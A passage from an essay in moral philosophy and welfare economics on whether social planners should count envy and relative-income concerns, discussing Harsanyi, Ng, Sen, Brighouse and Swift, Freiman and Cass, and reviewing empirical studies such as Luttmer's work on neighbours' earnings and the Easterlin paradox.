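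In practice, officials rarely know why people want things. Someone who votes to cap high salaries may be envious, or may fear that highly paid newcomers will push up his rent. Dworkin's solution for democracies is to give people rights that block the decisions most likely to result from external preferences. A right to choose one's sexual partner, for instance, protects people from a disapproving majority without anyone having to examine the majority's motives. No equally obvious right would block only envious decisions, because taxes and salary caps can have respectable purposes. A government that ignores relative concerns may even set the same tax as one that counts them.

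### When both neighbours would rather count their envy

Leaving envy out can violate the Pareto principle between two neighbours, as it did for the citizens who compared themselves with foreigners. Suppose Ana is about to put in a garden and Ben is about to buy a car. Each would gain 2 units of well-being from their own purchase but lose 3 units of utility through envy of the other's. Neither takes pride in having what the other lacks. In outcome X, neither of them buys anything, and in outcome Y, both do.

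| | Ana | Ben | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| X: well-being and utility | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Y: well-being | 12 | 12 | 24 |
| Y: utility | 9 | 9 | 18 |

Both prefer X when they consider everything they care about. With the envy left out, the total is 24 for Y and 20 for X, so a planner who launders their preferences picks Y.

This is especially awkward for Harsanyi. In the essay that Sen and Williams reprinted, the Pareto principle is one of the axioms from which he proves that social welfare must be a weighted sum of individual utilities. He calls it "a very weak and hardly objectionable moral postulate". But he states it for people's personal preferences, and he doesn't exclude envy from these until eight pages later. He could restate it to say that an outcome is better if everyone would prefer it with antisocial preferences set aside. The proof would still work if the remaining preferences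 were consistent enough. But the restated axiom is much less obvious, because it requires Ana and Ben to accept an outcome that each would give something up to avoid.

Some writers would rather give up the Pareto principle. Sen and Williams describe a Mr A who doesn't want to read a certain book but wants even more strongly for Ms B not to read it. They argue that the stronger wish needn't matter more morally, because A may have a right to decide what he reads but not what she reads. The same argument could apply to Ana's garden. But rights are a better reason to override a unanimous preference when someone insists on exercising them. Here, Ana would happily give up her garden if Ben gave up his car, so a planner who enforced Y in the name of their rights would help neither of them.

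Chang proposes to keep both the Pareto principle and the laundering of preferences, but to give the Pareto principle priority. If everyone prefers X, the planner chooses X, whatever their motives. She launders preferences only when people disagree, to decide whose interests to favor. Ben can't use his envy to stop Ana having a garden she wants, but the two of them can agree to do without gardens. If theirs are the only houses on the street, they don't need a planner to do this. Chang thinks of the protection from Ben's envy as a right that Ana can trade away.

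This is the best reply to the objection, but it makes the planner's choice sensitive to very small changes in feeling. If Ben lost 2.1 units to envy of the garden instead of 3, he would still just prefer X, and the planner would choose it. If he lost 1.9, he would just prefer Y. Ana and Ben would then disagree, so the planner would launder their preferences and pick Y, although Ana would still prefer X by a full unit. Chang acknowledges that such rules break some conditions that theorists often impose on social choices, but argues that those conditions are too strict. Large populations are also a problem, because one person without envy is enough to end the unanimity.

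### Whether the pain of envy still counts

Suppose a government gives no weight to Ben's wish for Ana to earn less. Ben's envy still keeps him awake at night, and if insomnia matters when a noisy road causes it, it is hard to see why it shouldn't matter when envy does.

Ng answers by separating two ways people care about others. Someone is "minding" if other people's lives affect how she feels, and "concerning" if they affect what she prefers even when they don't affect her feelings. To show that people can be concerning, Ng imagines the Devil forcing someone to press one of two buttons. One would make her extremely happy and send everyone else to hell. The other would make her very slightly less happy than that and send everyone else somewhere pleasant. She will forget everything afterwards, so she can't suffer from guilt. Ng would press the second button without hesitation and expects most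 people to do the same, accepting less happiness for the sake of others.

Under Ng's rule, a planner should count minding and leave out concerning. A mother's grief for her child is her own suffering, so counting it isn't double counting. Ng asks readers to imagine drawing lots to decide which of two people must die. The two are similar, except that one has no close friends and the other has many relatives who love her. Most people would hope that the second survives, because her death would cause more suffering. In an earlier paper, Ng (1990) calls the view that adds up happiness "welfare welfarism" and the view that adds up satisfied preferences "preference welfarism".

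The same rule would count the part of Ben's envy that he feels. If 2 of his 3 lost units are distress and 1 is a wish for Ana to have less, the total after her pay rise is 12 + 8 = 20, the same as before it. If all 3 are distress, the total is 19, and a planner who follows Ng should stop the rise, as would a planner who excluded nothing. The rule also counts a bigot's distress and a sadist's pleasure. Ng allows that a government might disregard many such feelings in practice because catering to them is difficult and has side effects, which is close to the welfarist's usual defence. So anyone who leaves envy out to protect people like Ana can't also count all the suffering that envy causes.

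The economist James Mirrlees suggests a narrower exception. Sen and Williams report that he would ignore some effects people have on each other when the person affected "could just decide not to be unhappy". That seems fair to someone who could put down the book and think about something else, but most envious people would stop feeling envy if they could.

Leaving the distress out altogether is also hard to accept. Suppose all 3 of Ben's lost units are distress, and a few sessions of counselling would cure him completely with a loss of half a unit.

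| | Total without Ben's distress | Total with Ben's distress |
|---|---|---|
| Pay rise, no counselling | 22 | 19 |
| Pay rise and counselling | 21.5 | 21.5 |
| No pay rise | 20 | 20 |

A planner who ignores Ben's distress will leave him miserable to save the half unit that counselling would cost. A planner who counts it will pay for the counselling, but will stop Ana's pay rise if no counselling is available. Most people would probably want the planner to help Ben if she can, and to let Ana have the money either way.

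She could get that order by counting Ben's distress as anything between 0.5 and 2 units. But Chang refuses merely to discount bigoted preferences, because a discount gives little protection when many people hold them, and enough envious colleagues could likewise outweigh Ana. Alternatively, the planner could treat Ben's distress as a reason to help him but never as a reason to take anything from Ana. This fits Harsanyi's argument well, because goodwill towards Ben requires people to care that he is suffering, but not to take from Ana to relieve it. It is harder to fit into his theory, because the same distress would count in one comparison and not in another, and the planner would no longer be maximising a single total.

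## The view that the interest behind the comparison should count

Ana's pay rise may do more than upset Ben. Suppose his colleagues start eating lunch at a restaurant he can't afford. His salary is the same as before, but he misses the gossip, the company and perhaps a chance of promotion. Some economists and philosophers would count losses like these but give no weight to the bare fact that he is behind. They would say the original example was wrong to assume that Ben's well-being stayed at 10. If missing lunch lowers it to 9, total well-being after the pay rise is 21, not 22, however he feels about Ana.

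### Linen shirts and shame

Adam Smith gave the classic example in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776). He supposed that the Greeks and Romans lived comfortably without linen. But in most of Europe in his day, a respectable day-labourer would have been ashamed to appear in public without a linen shirt, because people assumed that only very bad conduct could make anyone so poor. Leather shoes had become a necessity in England in the same way.

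The labourer needs a linen shirt only because other people have them, but he may neither envy anyone nor want a better shirt than theirs. Sen (1983), in *Poor, Relatively Speaking*, uses the example to distinguish achieving less than others from achieving less in absolute terms because one has fallen behind. The labourer wants to avoid shame, and it would not help him if everyone else were ashamed too.

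Sen explains the difference with a bicycle. The bicycle is a commodity, it enables its owner to get about, and getting about may give him pleasure. Sen calls this ability a capability, and argues that a person's standard of living consists of capabilities. He rejects ownership as the measure because a disabled owner may be unable to ride the bicycle, and pleasure because a contented peasant can be happier than a grumbling rich man without having a higher standard of living. So Sen, unlike a welfarist who counts feelings, would not measure Ben's loss by how upset he is.

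In Sen's terms, poverty is absolute in capabilities but often relative in commodities. The same capability can cost more in a richer society. If most families own cars, public transport may be so poor that a family without one is stranded, even if nobody looks down on them. A child may need a television to follow lessons in a country where teachers assume every home has one.

Poverty is still different from inequality. Sen says it would be absurd to call someone poor because he could buy only one Cadillac a day while others in his community could buy two. Inequality can also stay the same while poverty gets much worse. In the Dutch "hunger winter" of 1944–45, starvation was so widespread that a measure based only on the gaps between people could have missed it.

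A World Bank blog post describes how the economists Tony Atkinson and François Bourguignon tried to turn the idea into a poverty line. They proposed one line for physical survival and another for social inclusion, and counted a person as poor if their income fell below either. They set the inclusion line at a constant proportion of average income. The post objects that a linen shirt costs something even in the poorest country. A line at half the average would be $5 a day where the average is $10, but only 50 cents where it is $1, which may not be enough for a shirt. Adding a fixed $1 to both lines raises them to $6 and $1.50, so the line still rises with other people's incomes, but less than proportionally.

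### Why taking from the top can help those below

The labourer's shame depends on what other people think of him, but in some contests being behind harms people whatever anyone thinks. Suppose Ben takes his landlord to court, and each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total spent on lawyers. Ben spends $5,000 and the landlord spends $45,000, so Ben has a 10 per cent chance. If both double their spending, he still has a 10 per cent chance. If the court instead limits the landlord to $15,000, Ben's chance rises to 25 per cent, although his own lawyer is no better.

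Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift make a general argument about goods like this in *Equality, Priority, and Positional Goods* (2006). Many philosophers reject equality as an aim because it seems to favour "levelling down", taking things from the better off even when nobody gains. But Ben gains when his landlord loses the advantage, so prioritarians, who give extra weight to the worse off, have a reason to equalise spending on lawyers. People who only want everyone to have enough may have the same reason. Brighouse and Swift stress that this reason doesn't come from envy.

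They apply the argument to education, health and wealth. A job applicant's degree is worth less if the other applicants have better ones. A healthy applicant has an advantage over a sick one because they can work longer and harder. Wealth can matter even when people aren't competing, because those who have much less than others may lose self-respect or be excluded from social life.

Brighouse and Swift don't conclude that governments should always level down. In *More on Positional Goods* (2004), a blog post about an earlier version of the paper, Brighouse accepts that an inequality can leave people worse off in one respect but better off overall. For example, someone might lose a place at medical school to a person who later becomes a surgeon and saves his life.

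### Freiman's reply

Freiman (2013), in *Priority and position*, argues that education and wealth are not positional in the way this argument requires. Under his test, a good is positional only if increasing its supply cannot make it more valuable to those with less without changing their relative position. Lawyers pass the test in the example, because doubling both sides' spending did nothing for Ben. Freiman's own examples are votes and the starting gates in a race. If some runners start ahead of the others, moving every gate forward by the same distance doesn't help the runners at the back.

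He thinks education fails the test. Suppose Donna, who has a doctorate, beats Mary, who has a master's degree, to a research job. Donna then cures cancer, wins new funding and hires Mary for a better job than the one Mary lost. Mary is still less educated than Donna, but her degree has become more useful to her. The number of jobs is fixed at any given moment, but a rich shopper can also outbid a poor one for today's fixed supply of apples, and nobody calls apples positional, because farmers can grow more.

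This story shows only that education can help those who have less of it. Freiman accepts that a good might be positional in practice if growth came too slowly or did too little for the people at the bottom. To show how much growth might matter, he cites an estimate that each extra year of schooling adds 0.58 percentage points to a country's growth rate. If levelling down meant one year less school for the average person, growth might fall from 3 to 2.42 per cent. A worker on a starting salary of $20,000 would then lose nearly $400,000 over fifty years, about a sixth of his lifetime earnings.

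That is a lot to lose for a better place in the queue, but the calculation assumes a drastic policy. If a government stopped one person in fifty from spending four years on a doctorate, average schooling would fall by only about a month. The loss could still be large, because doctorates may do more for growth than other years of study, but the estimate doesn't show how large. Freiman calls his inquiry preliminary and says a proper comparison would need the details of a particular policy.

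He is more convincing about credentials. Like Tyssedal, he expects that if everyone had the same education, employers would find another way to choose between applicants, so applicants would try to stand out through chess, theatre or sport. Those activities would probably do less than education to create jobs.

People who are behind can also be helped without equalising. Cass (2023), in *Positional Goods and Social Equality*, suggests weakening the link between having more of a good and doing better as a result. For example, employers could be required to ignore any qualification beyond what the job needs. Cass cites the philosopher Debra Satz's observation that people in Sweden can reach high political office through the trade unions, without an elite education. A small-claims court that excluded lawyers would likewise make Ben's chances independent of the landlord's budget. Brighouse and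 Swift are right that people can lose a great deal by being behind, but that alone doesn't show that cutting down those ahead is the best remedy.

### Excusable envy

Feelings matter again when a person's self-respect is at risk. In *A Theory of Justice*, John Rawls described self-respect as a sense of one's own value, a conviction that one's plan of life is worth carrying out, and confidence in one's ability to do so. He thought some inequalities could be great enough to wound self-respect. As Cass quotes him, in such circumstances "no one can reasonably be asked to overcome his rancorous feelings".

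Rawls therefore excuses some envy without treating every envious wish as a claim. The relevant harm is the damage to a person's confidence in his own life, which would be a loss even if he felt no rancour. A man who has stopped applying for jobs because everyone treats him as a failure has suffered this loss, while a neighbour who merely grumbles about the rich has not.

Freiman doubts that narrowing differences in wealth would do much for self-respect. Since most comparisons are local, taxing distant billionaires may make little difference. People also care about their exact rank. The opera singer Maria Callas reportedly demanded one dollar more than the next highest-paid singer in any company she performed with. In 1965, the basketball player Bill Russell insisted on a salary of $100,001 because his rival Wilt Chamberlain had $100,000. Narrowing the gaps can leave rank unchanged. If three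 people earn 20, 60 and 100, and the government changes this to 40, 60 and 80, the poorest person still ranks last.

That change would help Smith's labourer a lot, though, because he could now buy the shirt. In the terms of *Positional Goods and the Size of Inequality* (2018), Callas's pride was ordinal, because only the order mattered to her. Shame at being unable to dress like other people is mostly cardinal, because it depends on the size of the gap, so a smaller gap can relieve the shame even if it doesn't affect the pride.

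### Nozick and the many ladders

Robert Nozick had a more fundamental doubt about equality as a cure. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he argued that people base their self-esteem on how they differ from others. In Freiman's example, an American student today may take pride in being able to write Latin, but the Roman poet Lucretius presumably did not, because the people around him could write it too. Nozick suggested that if a government equalised one thing by which people judge themselves, they would compare something else instead, and different people might come last.

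This is plausible about self-esteem in the sense of thinking that one does something well, but less plausible about the belief that one is entitled to the same treatment as anybody else. Nobody is proud of having one vote, but someone would have good reason to feel humiliated if the law gave him half a vote, and equal votes protect everyone from that humiliation. Cass argues that equal standing as a citizen works the same way. It is relative by definition, so a government can't provide it by giving everybody more while keeping some people below others.

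For self-esteem, Nozick's remedy was to have many kinds of excellence and let people give most weight to the ones they do well in. Suppose Ana scores 9 out of 10 for income and 3 for chess, while Ben scores 3 for income and 9 for chess. Ana gives income a weight of 0.8 and chess 0.2, and Ben reverses these weights.

| | Ana's overall score | Ben's overall score |
|---|---|---|
| By Ana's weights | 7.8 | 4.2 |
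| By Ben's weights | 4.2 | 7.8 |

Each person is ahead by their own standard, so both can be satisfied even though each ranking has only one first place.

More rankings also give more people a chance to do well in one. If ability in one activity were unrelated to ability in another, seven activities would be enough to put just over half of a large population in the top tenth of at least one, and 22 would be enough for nine people in ten. Freiman cites psychological research suggesting that people tend to value what they are good at. He adds that economic growth creates new ways to gain status, such as softball leagues, film festivals and online games, and gives people the time and money to pursue them. Rawls similarly expected that a society with many associations would divide into groups that paid little attention to each other's advantages.

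The calculation is too optimistic because abilities tend to go together and money helps with many of them. Freiman himself notes that people need a fairly high absolute standard of living to take part in many of these activities. If lessons and equipment cost a lot, a rich person is likely to do well in several activities, while a poor person may be unable to take part in any.

Other people's weights matter too. Even if Ben cares mostly about chess, his landlord cares about his income. If everyone he deals with uses Ana's weights, he may keep his pride and still lose his flat. Cass similarly objects to Freiman that someone who wins a Paralympic event may gain self-respect and still face stigma outside sport. Cass also retells a story that the philosopher T. M. Scanlon discusses, in which officials refused a woman's request to restore welfare payments for her granddaughter. A neighbour in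 designer clothes then went back on her behalf and apparently got the payments restored. The woman's standing in her church or bowling club would not have helped her with those officials.

So most people can probably find something they value and do reasonably well in, even if far fewer can be near the top. This protects their self-esteem better than it protects them from exclusion, because they can't choose which ranking an official or employer will use. Cass suggests that having less than the rich would be less of a threat if money could buy more consumer goods but not better schools, better health care or more political influence. Attitudes can also change, but not always for the better. He notes that great wealth carried a stigma in Maoist China, but that stigma was still a way of ranking people.

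### A degree, a watch, a salary and an illness

A graduate who complains that too many people now have degrees may well have lost something, because his own degree is less help in getting a job. But each new graduate has the same interest in getting a good job, so his loss gives him no claim to stop them from getting degrees. A planner should ask how to give people decent prospects at the least cost, which could mean creating jobs, changing how employers choose, or spending more on poor children's schools. In *Poverty, Partiality, and the Purchase of Expensive Education*, Freiman disputes the claim that restricting what other parents spend on private schools benefits poor students, but he doesn't object to spending public money on poor students.

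The owner of a luxury watch has a weaker complaint when everyone else buys one, because he has only stopped being unusual. If clients refuse to trust a salesman with a cheap watch, he does have an interest in owning an expensive one, but only to keep his job, and that interest would be served just as well if clients stopped looking at his wrist. The maker also has some responsibility, because a company that keeps its watches scarce to protect their prestige creates the disadvantage that its customers pay to avoid. Halliday and Hankins (2020), in *Positional Goods and Upstream Agency*, observe that philosophers have said less about those who supply positional goods or give them their value than about the people competing for them.

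If Ana is paid more than Ben for the same work, done equally well, he can object without being envious. He has as much money as before, but the difference may mean that his employer thinks less of him. Cass argues that equal standing among citizens depends partly on how much people receive, and partly on why they receive it and on everyone knowing the reason. His subject is citizenship, but the point applies fairly well to wages. Ben has little reason to feel insulted if Ana is paid more because of a clerical error, but good reason if the firm pays him less because he is an immigrant. Cutting Ana's pay or raising Ben's would remove the difference, but raising Ben's would also give him the money he should have had. Callas had no such complaint, since equal pay would not have insulted her, and two singers can't each earn a dollar more than the other.

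Pleasure at a rival's illness is the hardest case to classify, because the rival's health may affect something the pleased person has a real interest in. If Ben and a colleague want the same promotion and the colleague falls ill, Ben's chances improve. His interest in the promotion counts, but it already counted before the illness, and his colleague has the same interest as well as an interest in being healthy. Neither Ben's interest nor his pleasure gives anyone a reason to make the colleague ill or withhold treatment. If Ben is still pleased about the illness after he gets the job, or if he was never going to apply, his pleasure has no such interest behind it and adds nothing to his claim.

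### When envy calls itself an interest

Almost any envious person can describe his case in this way. The man with one Cadillac can say that he is ashamed to park it beside his neighbours' two. If he means it, he lacks the same capability as Smith's labourer, that of appearing in public without shame. Peacock, in an essay on Sen's work, calls such people the "affluent poor" and treats them as a logical consequence of Sen's approach. If mentioning shame or self-respect is enough to turn envy into a claim, counting interests will give much the same results as counting envy.

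One safeguard is to ask for a description of the loss that doesn't mention anyone else having more. "I can't get to work" and "the clerk won't serve me" pass, but "she earns more than I do" does not. The interest should also be one that can be satisfied. The labourer can go out once he has a decent shirt, whereas someone who wants to be the best-dressed man in town needs a better shirt every time his rivals buy one.

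Another test is to imagine that the interest is met but the gap stays the same. Suppose Ben's firm starts paying for everybody's lunch. If he stops minding Ana's salary, his objection was about lunch. If he minds just as much, his objection is envy, and someone who counts only interests can ignore it. The same test works for a child who needs a television for her lessons, since the school could lend her one without making her parents any richer.

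People's own reports are weak evidence of the interest behind a comparison, because they have a reason to present envy as need and may not know the difference. Other people's behavior is better evidence. Researchers could send equally qualified applicants to job interviews, some in cheap clothes and some in expensive ones, and compare how often each group is hired. If clothes made no difference, the applicants' interest in employment would not support a claim to better clothes.

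Self-respect is harder to check because the injury is in the person's own mind. A man may be hurt that a woman earns more than he does, and may lose confidence in his whole plan of life. His distress is real and could pass the other tests, since he would be content with equal pay. Rawls's word "reasonably" excludes him only if there is a standard for what people can reasonably be asked to put up with. A plausible standard is whether everyone could have the thing at the same time. Everyone can be free of the shame Smith described, but men can't all have a guarantee against being out-earned by women unless women give up their equal standing. People competing for a job can all have a fair chance at it, even though they can't all get it.

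This standard assumes that people are equals, and studying what the man has lost cannot show that they are. Counting interests therefore still requires a moral judgement about which losses matter, as Harsanyi's exclusion of ill will did. But it makes the judgement easier to argue about, because the person has to say what he has lost, and others can check much of what he says.

Even when an interest passes every test, providing more of the good may not be the best way to serve it. Cass imagines a very rich society in which people need cashmere shirts and crocodile-leather shoes to be taken seriously. Someone without crocodile shoes might lose jobs and friends. But if the government gave everyone a pair, people might start looking for something rarer, so it would do better to persuade them to stop judging each other by their shoes.

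## How much other people's income affects satisfaction

The choice between counting envy, ignoring it and looking for the interest behind it matters much only if envy is strong. If Ana's pay rise lowered Ben's utility by 0.01 units instead of 3, almost any planner would allow it. Researchers' estimates of the effect's size differ widely depending on their methods.

A simple formula puts many of their results on one scale. Let a person's utility be

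*U* = ln *y* − *γ* ln *ȳ*,

where *y* is his income and *ȳ* is the average income of the people he compares himself with. This is the same as (1 − *γ*) ln *y* + *γ* ln(*y*/*ȳ*), so *γ* is the degree of positionality. If *γ* is 0.4, doubling everyone's income does him only 60 per cent as much good as doubling his alone. If *γ* is 1, general growth does him no good at all.

### Choosing between imaginary worlds

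In Solnick and Hemenway's question about income, a person with this utility prefers $50,000 among people earning $25,000 to $100,000 among people earning $200,000 if

ln 50 − *γ* ln 25 > ln 100 − *γ* ln 200.

This requires *γ* to be more than ln 2/ln 8, which is one third. So if the formula is right, then for everyone who chose the smaller income, more than a third of the benefit of extra income comes from being better off than others. One question can't show how much more, because someone with a *γ* of 0.35 gives the same answer as someone who cares only about relative income.

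Asking several questions narrows the range for a person's *γ*. Suppose the smaller income is only $30,000, and the others in that world still earn $25,000. Only someone with a *γ* above 0.58 would now choose it, so a person who would accept $50,000 but not $30,000 must have a *γ* between 0.33 and 0.58. Johansson-Stenman, Carlsson and Daruvala (2002) used similar choices, and asked people to pick a society for an imaginary grandchild so that they would think less about their own present position. Alpizar and colleagues (2005), in *How much do we care about absolute versus relative income and consumption*, extended the approach to particular goods. Aronsson and colleagues' figure of up to 50 or 60 per cent roughly indicates the upper end of such estimates.

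People may choose the smaller income for reasons other than envy. They may hope for influence, doubt that prices are really the same, or assume that anyone who earns half as much as everyone else is being cheated, and object to that unfair treatment. Also, nobody loses money by choosing the smaller income in a questionnaire.

These reasons would all make people look more positional than they are, but another error could make them look less positional. The economists Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin argue that people underestimate how much new neighbours or colleagues will change their standards. Someone who buys a small house in a rich district because the address impresses his old friends may soon be comparing it with the bigger houses next door. If respondents make the same mistake about an imaginary world, they will overestimate how much the $100,000 would please them.

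Solnick's later research suggests that many people want to be only slightly better off than others. The University of Vermont summarised her findings as Americans wanting to be "just ahead of the Joneses". Someone with this preference would gain little from a neighbour's ruin.

### Why people compare some goods more than others

Solnick and Hemenway also asked about other things, including holidays, looks and praise from a supervisor. *Mea Culpa*, another post on Overcoming Bias, quotes their results. In 1998, attractiveness and intelligence were among the most positional goods, and holiday time was the least positional. In 2005, health and safety were among the least positional, and people made more positional choices about good things, such as restaurant meals, than about bad ones, such as unpleasant dental work.

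Visibility explains part of this pattern, since neighbours rarely see a smoke alarm or know how many days off someone has left. It also matters whether people can judge a thing without comparing it with what others have. A patient can tell that a tooth hurts without knowing how much other patients' teeth hurt, but it is hard to say what being clever would mean if nobody were less clever. Festinger's theory predicts this difference.

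Attractiveness and intelligence also help people win partners and jobs, so someone who wants to be better-looking than others may only want the partner or job, not the higher rank itself. Praise from a supervisor is similar, because it won't help anyone get promoted if she praises everybody equally.

Safety differs from income because the harm from a positional choice would be so great. A person might have to choose between a yearly risk of death of 2 in 10,000 when everyone else's is 4 in 10,000, and a risk of 1 in 10,000 when everyone else's is 0.5 in 10,000. The first option would make him safer than others but double his own risk of dying. The numbers mirror those in the question about income, but most people would find the first option much harder to defend than its counterpart for income.

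Solnick and Hemenway's respondents made more positional choices about public goods, such as neighbourhood playgrounds, than about private ones. Perhaps people compare their neighbourhood with others, either out of local pride or because it affects the value of their homes. Alpizar and colleagues explain that Ng and others used relative concerns to argue that governments should provide more public goods than an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits would recommend. That argument assumes that people compare private goods but not public ones, which Solnick and Hemenway's result calls into question.

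The evidence on who compares themselves with others most is also inconsistent. *Mea Culpa* quotes one study in which women cared more about relative income and consumption than men did, but in 2005 Solnick and Hemenway found no significant effect of sex, age or income.

### Richer neighbours

Economists can study the effect of other people's income without asking about imaginary worlds, by comparing how happy people say they are with what their neighbours earn. In *Neighbors as Negatives*, Luttmer (2004) used interviews from an American survey of families, conducted in 1987–88 and again in 1992–94. His main sample has 8,944 observations of couples who were married or living together on both occasions. They rated their happiness from 1 to 7. He matched each couple to an area with about 144,000 inhabitants on average, so their "neighbours" are roughly the population of a medium-sized town.

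In his main analysis, he estimated an area's earnings from the jobs people there did and what those jobs paid in the rest of the country. He did not use actual local earnings because people in a badly run town might be both poorer and less happy. His method removes the effect of most local shocks.

Happiness fell as neighbours' earnings rose, with the couple's own income and many other characteristics held constant. The coefficient was −0.208 on the logarithm of neighbours' earnings and 0.121 on the logarithm of the couple's own income. The coefficient on own income is probably too low, because people report their incomes inaccurately and because the value of a couple's home captures some of the benefit of being rich. When Luttmer corrected for this, the coefficients were −0.279 for neighbours' earnings and 0.365 for own income. These corrected coefficients imply the following changes on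 the seven-point scale.

| Change | Effect on happiness |
|---|---|
| Own income doubles | +0.25 |
| Neighbours' earnings double | −0.19 |
| Both double | +0.06 |

In the formula, *γ* is 0.279/0.365, or about 0.76. More than three quarters of the benefit of a higher income would disappear if the neighbours' earnings rose in the same proportion. But the two coefficients are not significantly different in size, so the data do not rule out a *γ* of 1.

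*γ* is high partly because a person's own income also has a fairly small effect on happiness, so a high *γ* does not mean that neighbours' earnings matter a lot compared with everything else in life. In a version that uses only one partner's answers, being unemployed lowered happiness by 0.26, even with income held constant. Neighbours' earnings would have to almost triple to lower it as much.

### Whether the neighbours' money is to blame

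People don't choose where to live at random, and rich areas differ from poor ones in many ways. Luttmer tested the main alternative explanations by changing the sample or the controls, and the table shows how the coefficient on neighbours' earnings changed. An estimate more than about twice its standard error is unlikely to be due to chance.

| Possible explanation | What Luttmer changed | Coefficient | Standard error |
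|---|---|---|---|
| (Main result) | Nothing | −0.208 | 0.052 |
| Naturally happier people choose poorer areas | Followed the same people over time | −0.232 | 0.135 |
| Poorer states are more pleasant to live in | Compared areas within the same state | −0.189 | 0.065 |
| Something else affects people who move | Left out people who had moved | −0.204 | 0.063 |
| Prices are higher where earnings are higher | Used national pay for the couple's jobs instead of their own income and home value | −0.123 | 0.050 |

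The result survives these checks, but they are less conclusive than they look. When Luttmer followed only people who stayed in the same area, the coefficient was 0.212 with a standard error of 1.421, which is too imprecise to be informative. The estimate of −0.232 must therefore come mostly from people who moved, and moving house changes many things besides the neighbours' earnings. The coefficient also shrinks by about 40 per cent in the check for prices, so local prices may account for some of the effect. However, this check also measures a couple's own income less exactly.

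Another worry is that people in rich areas may use the happiness scale differently. A man who calls himself tall means tall compared with other men, so if everyone grew by ten centimetres, no more men would call themselves tall. Similarly, people with rich neighbours might give themselves a lower score because they have a higher standard for "very happy", even if they feel no worse.

Luttmer therefore looked at questions whose meaning should change less. People with richer neighbours worried more often about paying their bills, and couples argued more often about money, but not significantly more about sex, children or in-laws. This makes it less likely that rescaling explains the whole result. But people can worry about bills without envying their neighbours, as parents in one of Frank's expenditure cascades would.

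People with richer neighbours scored no worse on average on a list of depression symptoms, such as poor appetite and restless sleep, although a smaller share of them were nearly free of symptoms. Someone who counts only suffering should therefore be careful about treating a small drop in reported happiness as misery.

Luttmer also has some evidence that comparison causes the effect. The coefficient was −0.314 for people who socialised with a neighbour at least once a month and −0.121 for those who did so less often. Seeing a lot of relatives, colleagues or friends from outside the neighbourhood made no significant difference. Renters did not suffer more than homeowners, as they should have if neighbours' earnings mattered only because they pushed up rents. People also seemed to respond mainly to neighbours with a similar level of education, although the samples were too small to be sure.

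In the second round of interviews, people rated their satisfaction with eleven parts of their lives. Most of the effect of neighbours' earnings disappeared once Luttmer took account of how satisfied people were with their homes, their finances and their leisure time. Leisure is more surprising than the other two, since holiday time was the least positional good in Solnick and Hemenway's survey. Luttmer suggests that people spend less on services like cleaning and gardening so they can afford things their neighbours can see, and then have to do these jobs themselves. Comparison with neighbours may therefore reduce people's leisure even if they never compare leisure itself, as Frank's argument about overspending predicts.

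### When other people's wealth helps

Having rich neighbours also has advantages. They pay taxes that fund schools and parks, and they may offer people work. Their success may also be a sign of what others can expect, as in Hirschman's tunnel. Ifcher, Zarghamee and Graham (2016), in *Local Neighbors as Positives, Regional Neighbors as Negatives*, consider four ways other people's income can affect someone: through public goods, the cost of living, expectations about future income, and direct feelings such as envy or altruism. In American survey data from Gallup, they found that well-being was higher when median income in a person's ZIP code was higher, but lower when median income in the whole metropolitan area was higher.

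Public goods and prices could explain this without envy. A family benefits from the safe streets and good schools of a rich ZIP code, but gets little from a rich suburb twenty miles away, which may still push up rents across the region. Luttmer's areas are larger than a typical ZIP code and smaller than a big metropolitan area, so his negative result doesn't necessarily conflict with this one. But his finding that neighbours matter more to people who socialise with them suggests that people compare themselves most with those who live nearby. If so, the benefits of living near rich people must outweigh the harm from comparison.

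The effect may also depend on a person's own income. *Reference Income & Well-Being*, an unsigned online analysis, uses 2.1 million Gallup interviews from 2008 to 2017, in which people rated their lives on a ladder from worst to best. Middle earners' ratings were 0.13 lower in the richest tenth of counties than in the poorest tenth, while low earners' were 0.06 higher and high earners' were nearly the same. The analysis is unweighted and compares places rather than tracking them over time, so it deserves less trust than its sample size suggests. Still, a simple dislike of being behind would not explain why low earners, who are furthest behind in a rich county, gave slightly higher ratings there.

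Results are more mixed in poor countries than in rich ones. A farmer with no bank or insurance might borrow money from a prosperous neighbour after a bad harvest. Ravallion and Lokshin (2012), in *Who Cares about Relative Deprivation?*, built a model for survey data from Malawi in which better-off friends and neighbours can help as well as hurt. Researchers who assume that better-off friends and neighbours can only hurt may mistake a weak overall effect for a lack of envy, when practical benefits could be offsetting strong envy.

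Lotteries offer a cleaner test, because chance decides which neighbours get rich. *Inequality at Work* (Card, Mas and colleagues, 2011) cites a study by Peter Kuhn and others, who found that people were no less happy after their neighbours won. This counts against the idea that any increase in a neighbour's wealth hurts. But a prize raises the wealth of only a few households, and it doesn't make anyone else look less competent. A neighbour's promotion might, so it could hurt more than a prize of the same value.

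### The Easterlin paradox

If people care mainly about relative income, making a whole country richer should do little for its happiness. In 1974 the economist Richard Easterlin argued that richer people within a country say they are happier than poorer people, but average happiness doesn't seem to rise as the country gets richer. He concluded from this pattern, now called the Easterlin paradox, that happiness depends mainly on relative income.

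Average happiness could look flat for other reasons. People may get used to higher incomes without comparing themselves with anyone, as in Rayo and Becker's model. They may also rescale their answers, so that the same score stands for greater happiness than before. Or average happiness may be rising too slowly to notice. Luttmer's estimates imply that doubling everyone's income, which takes 35 years at 2 per cent annual growth, raises happiness by only 0.06 points. A rise that small would be hard to distinguish from no change using two surveys of 1,500 people each, taken 35 years apart.

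In 2008, Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers challenged the paradox. Using data on more countries, they found that people in richer countries were clearly happier, and that happiness generally rose as economies grew. A given percentage difference in income was also associated with about the same difference in happiness between countries as within them.

The similarity Stevenson and Wolfers found implies a *γ* close to zero. The national average is the same for everyone in a country, so the difference in happiness between a richer and a poorer person there reflects the full benefit of income. Between countries the average differs too, so a share *γ* of that benefit should disappear. If people compared themselves with the national average and *γ* were 0.76, income would matter only about a quarter as much between countries as within them.

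The tendency of rich people to live near other rich people could help reconcile this with Luttmer. If everyone compared themselves only with neighbours who had exactly the same income, comparison would reduce the benefit of income as much within countries as between them, so the relationship between income and satisfaction would look the same in both cases whatever *γ* was. Real neighbourhoods are not that segregated, so this can explain only part of the difference. Rich countries may also be happier for reasons other than their residents' incomes, since countries differ in health, safety and the quality of government.

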